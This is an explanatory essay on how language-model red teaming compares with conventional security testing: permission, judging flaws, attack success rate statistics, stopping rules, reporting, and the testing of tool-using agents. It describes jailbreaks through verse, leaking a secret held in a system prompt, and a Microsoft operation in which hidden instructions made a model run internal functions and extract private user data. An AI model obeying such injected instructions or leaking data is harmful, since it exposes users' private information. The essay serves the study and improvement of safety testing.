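| Evidence of success | The server's reply | The tester's opinion of the answer |
| Typical record | The steps, and a standard number for the type of weakness | A screenshot |
| Repair | Update FFmpeg and cut it off from the network | Train the model on similar requests, though another genre may still work |

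### Permission, harm and skill

Conventional testers agree on limits before they start. NIST's glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* describes detailed guidelines that also authorize the testers to carry out the agreed activities without asking again. Such testing may be done to find vulnerabilities in a system or network, or to check that it complies with a policy, according to the NIST guide by Souppaya and Scarfone (2008). People who attack public chatbots usually have no agreed rules of engagement, which is how a lab in the dataset interviews could lose its access to OpenAI's models because it did red teaming research.

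Microsoft's testers choose a harm first, then work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. Many hobbyists had no target in mind when they began. Inie and colleagues report a consensus that red teaming requires a target goal, but they also describe their participants' tinkering as generally open-ended, so some of what they studied wasn't red teaming by that definition.

Deciding what counts as a flaw is also harder. NVIDIA divides the field into security red teaming, which looks for breaches of properties such as confidentiality, and content-based red teaming, which looks for output that breaks a "behavior contract". This contract can be written or implied, and people can easily disagree about an implied one. Instructions for raising the dead would be cruel on a bereavement charity's website but might be what a player wanted in a fantasy game, whereas the video flaw would be a flaw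 in either product.

NIST defines a conventional red team as a group that imitates adversaries. Bullwinkel and colleagues' team also plays ordinary users, including people in distress, because they think a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone has worked to produce it.

Judging the result of an attack can take a lot of technical skill, even if writing the attack in plain language takes little. When neither Bullwinkel and colleagues nor a language model could assess an answer in a specialised field such as medicine, they used outside experts. NVIDIA expects security findings to go to people with a security background, and content findings to ethics or legal teams.

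### One bad answer in 100

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that conventional vulnerabilities are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to rate for severity. When a prompt gets a harmful answer from a language model, the tester may not know how likely it is to happen again, why it happened or how serious it is.

One bad answer in 100 regenerations is even harder to interpret than the 12 in participant 16's example of a "12% toxic" model. If the attempts are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of bad answers runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%.

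That range also applies only to one prompt under one set of conditions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that a harm rate depends on the model and on how the tester gets the answers, how many they sample and how they score them.

A single bad answer can be evidence that a prompt's harm rate is the lower of two candidates. Kaur weighs a result by comparing how likely it would be under each rate. If a prompt produces bad answers either 4% or 2% of the time, the chance of seeing exactly one in 100 answers is about 7% at the higher rate and 27% at the lower one, so the result favours the lower rate by almost four to one. If the candidates are 1% and 0.5%, the chances are about 37% and 30%, and the same result slightly favours the higher rate.

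A prompt that rarely produces a bad answer matters more when the user is willing to repeat it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance of success has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. An attacker who keeps trying can rely on it, while someone who sends it once probably won't see the bad answer.

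NVIDIA says that if testers get a failure even once, the failure is possible. That is enough to show that a weakness exists, but not to decide whether it should delay a release.

### When to stop

Inie and colleagues compare many red teaming tasks to "wicked problems", a term they take from a 1973 article on planning by Rittel and Webber. Reducing homelessness in a town is a wicked problem because the town can always do more, nobody can list every possible policy, and homelessness may be a symptom of another problem, such as high rents.

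The study applies four features of wicked problems to red teaming, and participant 13's poem illustrates each one. First, there is no clear stopping rule, so he could have accepted the first plausible verse or asked for fuller instructions. Second, he couldn't have listed every request that might work. Third, every solution is a one-shot operation, because the next attack has a new goal or a changed model. Fourth, the failure may be a symptom of another problem, such as safety training that doesn't carry over well to verse.

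The one-shot feature of wicked problems fits red teaming least well, because testers can start a new conversation or regenerate an answer with almost no effort. The study counts both as techniques. The comparison probably suits developers better than attackers, since developers have to make a model refuse dangerous requests without making it useless. Inie and colleagues also call the developers' side of the work wicked.

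In conventional testing, it is clearer when to stop testing for an individual flaw. Once Microsoft had updated FFmpeg, a tester could send the same file again and see whether the attack still worked. But this wouldn't show that the application had no other flaws. NVIDIA considers the range of possible attacks infinite in both kinds of red teaming. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that cybersecurity aims in practice to make an attack cost more than it is worth. For Microsoft's Phi-3 models, they alternated between attacks and repairs, which they call "break-fix cycles".

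Kaur's method also helps a tester who has found nothing decide when to stop. If 138 prompts produce no bad answers, the odds that the harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% double, and after 458 they are ten times higher. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 answers, doubling the odds in favour of half that rate would take about 139,000 prompts, more than the 100,000 that Kaur uses as a practical limit.

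A skilled tester may need far fewer attempts. Kaur imagines a campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A single failure then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. A campaign that would break both kinds 90% of the time provides no evidence when it fails. This is a good argument for using skilled people, but the percentages are invented, and testers could apply it only if they knew how often their methods break safe and unsafe models.

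### Obedience and failure

Hobbyists often wanted the model to obey them, while professionals wanted to find ways it could fail, so they would judge the poem differently. Participant 13 could count it as a success and stop, but a professional would go on to check whether a poem would also get the model to give instructions for something dangerous.

In NVIDIA's account of red teaming, the effort needed to produce a harm also matters. A harm that appears after one sentence is often more concerning than one that takes a long, complicated conversation. By this standard, the poem is quite worrying because a simple request was enough to produce it, although its content was harmless.

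Participant 26 made success less a matter of opinion by writing the system prompt himself and including a rule against revealing the final answer. Because he knew the answer, he could tell whether the model had leaked it or made something up. This is close to conventional testing, where there is usually a fact to check. The method works for secrets but not for judgments such as whether a story is racist.

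### Comparing attack success rates

Hardly anyone would describe a software flaw like the one in FFmpeg with a percentage, but researchers often report an attack success rate for language models. They use it to claim that one model is safer than another, or one attack more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the evidence often doesn't support these claims. A fair comparison requires rates that accurately measure comparable things.

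One example from Chouldechova and colleagues is an earlier study that reported an 89% success rate for a new attack and 31% for an established one. For the new attack, the researchers sampled 392 answers to each harmful request, using 49 combinations of settings. A program picked the most promising answer, and the request counted as a success if that answer passed. The established attack got only one final answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to testing a drug by comparing two-year survival among treated patients with three-year survival among untreated ones.

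They also sent each of 160 plain requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was successful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the jailbreak's apparent success could have come from repetition.

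An automated judge can make one of two equally safe models look safer by making different mistakes on each. Suppose both models give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, it flags 90% of the harmful answers and 30% of the harmless ones, which gives a reported attack success rate of 60%. For the second, it flags 76% of the harmful answers and 16% of the harmless ones, which gives a rate of 46%.

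Some of the requests aren't harmful, such as one in the same set of 160 that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the set's ten requests about political activities, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline.

An earlier workshop version of Chouldechova and colleagues' work, *Red Teaming*, says that success rates generally shouldn't be compared across time, settings or systems. The full paper is more useful because it explains when a comparison is reasonable. The researchers also exempt red teaming that aims only to find examples of bad behaviour, which covers most of what the hobbyists did.

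### Recording and repairing a flaw

For each attack, Microsoft's team records the system, the person the team is imitating, the steps, the weakness and the impact. The weakness behind the video flaw is listed in a public catalogue as CWE-918. The team used the same form when it tested an image generator for gender bias by requesting pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss, 50 times per prompt. It recorded that weakness only as "model bias". Both records are clear about what happened, but a developer can learn what to repair only from the first.

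Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for human red teamers usually let them report findings in flexible formats for other people to interpret, while automated testers have to follow a fixed structure. Flexible formats suit surprising discoveries but make them harder to compare or pass on. Many hobbyists kept few records.

It can also be unclear who should receive a report. The owner of the video application could fix its copy of FFmpeg, but a jailbreak may work on models from several companies. Majumdar and colleagues recommend centres that would pass reports to everyone affected. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model. They also want standard report forms and legal protection for people who test in good faith. Gillespie and colleagues note that confidentiality agreements may currently stop a company's own testers from raising concerns in public.

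Repairing a model can cause new problems. Inie and colleagues warn against trying to fix bias by forcing more diversity into the output, citing Google's Gemini, which produced images of America's founding fathers and Nazis as Black people. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that defences can reduce the risk from hidden instructions but not eliminate it. They advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted text could produce any output, including any private information it was given.

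### Does jailbreaking count as red teaming?

Some practitioners would say that participant 13 wasn't red teaming. In *AI Red Teaming Explained by AI Red Teamers*, Stephens reserves the term for attacks on real applications that contain AI. He considers jailbreaks and tests of whether a model "will say bad things" part of safety research. The distinction matters in practice because a company that pays for a red team probably wants to know whether an outsider can steal its customers' data, and getting a model to write forbidden poems wouldn't show that.

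Stephens claims the experts all seem to agree with him, but his evidence is a conversation with one of them, a hacker called Rez0. His own poll on X found no agreement. He also runs a security consultancy, so the narrower definition favours the kind of work he sells.

NVIDIA uses "red teaming" for both security and content testing, and advises people to specify which they mean. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, accept red teaming as a "big-tent idea" but say that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". The name can also have legal consequences. An October 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers of certain high-risk models to share the results of "red-team safety tests". Under Stephens's definition, it would be unclear whether those tests included jailbreaks.

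Some people stress the continuity with older security work, also with good reason. Both kinds of tester look at a system as an adversary would, and Microsoft's AI red team grew out of the company's existing red teams. Inie and colleagues trace prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injection to develop as the buffer overflow did, a flaw that lets too much input overwrite a program's memory. Buffer overflows were a serious problem in the early 2000s and still exist, but better software design has largely contained them.

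Prompt injection resembles SQL injection more in how the attack works than in how it can be fixed. Programmers can prevent most SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. In the winter of 2022–23, Participant 13 called prompt injection "currently unfixable" because a language model had no such separation. Developers have since trained models to give some instructions priority over others, which helps but still depends on the model following its training.

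It seems reasonable to call both conventional security testing and the testing of language models red teaming, and to state the target each time. Ren and colleagues say that the boundaries between conventional red teaming, content moderation and discrimination audits are increasingly blurred, so a strict definition would be hard to apply to a team that does all three.

### Testing the whole system

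Majumdar and colleagues think both sides define red teaming too narrowly. They see it as a way of questioning a plan, and complain that AI companies mostly look for flaws in models they have already built. They want testing at two levels. The "micro" level is the model itself, where they adopt the strategies from the 28 interviews. The "macro" level covers seven stages of a system's life: first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

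A bereavement charity that followed this advice would start by asking whether it needed a chatbot. During design, its red team would consider whether grieving people might come to depend on the chatbot. Later, the team would check whether the chatbot's behaviour had changed and what happened to the conversations after the charity shut it down. If a tester got the poem about raising the dead, the charity would report the problem to the model's developer and also reconsider how it used the chatbot.

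Majumdar and colleagues call work across these levels "meta-level" red teaming. It includes looking for risks that arise only when models, people and other software interact.

Microsoft's experience supports testing the application as well as the model. In one operation, Bullwinkel and colleagues used prompts in a less common language to find an application's internal functions. They then used hidden instructions to make the model write a script that ran those functions and extracted private user data. A test of the model alone could have missed this, because the damage depended on what the application let the model do.

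The full proposal is harder to accept as a definition of red teaming, because it includes so much ordinary planning and risk management that a company could struggle to say what its red team wasn't responsible for. Majumdar and colleagues haven't tested the proposal, and they admit that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer well to systems whose output is partly random.

### Models that act through tools

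Many newer applications let a model search files, send emails or run code. Stephens says testing applications with AI features looks much like conventional application testing. Most of the findings he describes are familiar, such as private data leaking through a link or a web page running an attacker's code. But the attack can be much easier than before. In his example, a user simply asks the model for another person's date of birth.

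The guidance in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) also covers much the same decisions as the rules of engagement in conventional security testing. It recommends that testers of high-risk systems write down whether the imagined attacker is an insider, which tools the attacker can use and how far the attacker may deceive people. Testers should also define success in advance, for example as leaked data or unauthorised use of a tool.

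This advice, though, doesn't show what testers actually do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition and notes that earlier contests have produced millions of attacks on models. Such collections are good evidence of what people try, but weaker evidence of how they choose a target or decide to stop. Stephens describes the work more directly, but the account is short, and Stephens sells this kind of work.

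When a model can use tools, testing it is probably closer to conventional security testing in how testers set the scope and judge success. If the model emails a customer's file to a stranger, testers don't need to debate whether the output was offensive. But Stephens says that the same input can produce different results over time, which makes fully automated testing difficult. If a tester repeats the request and the model refuses to send the file, the tester still may not know whether anyone has fixed the problem.
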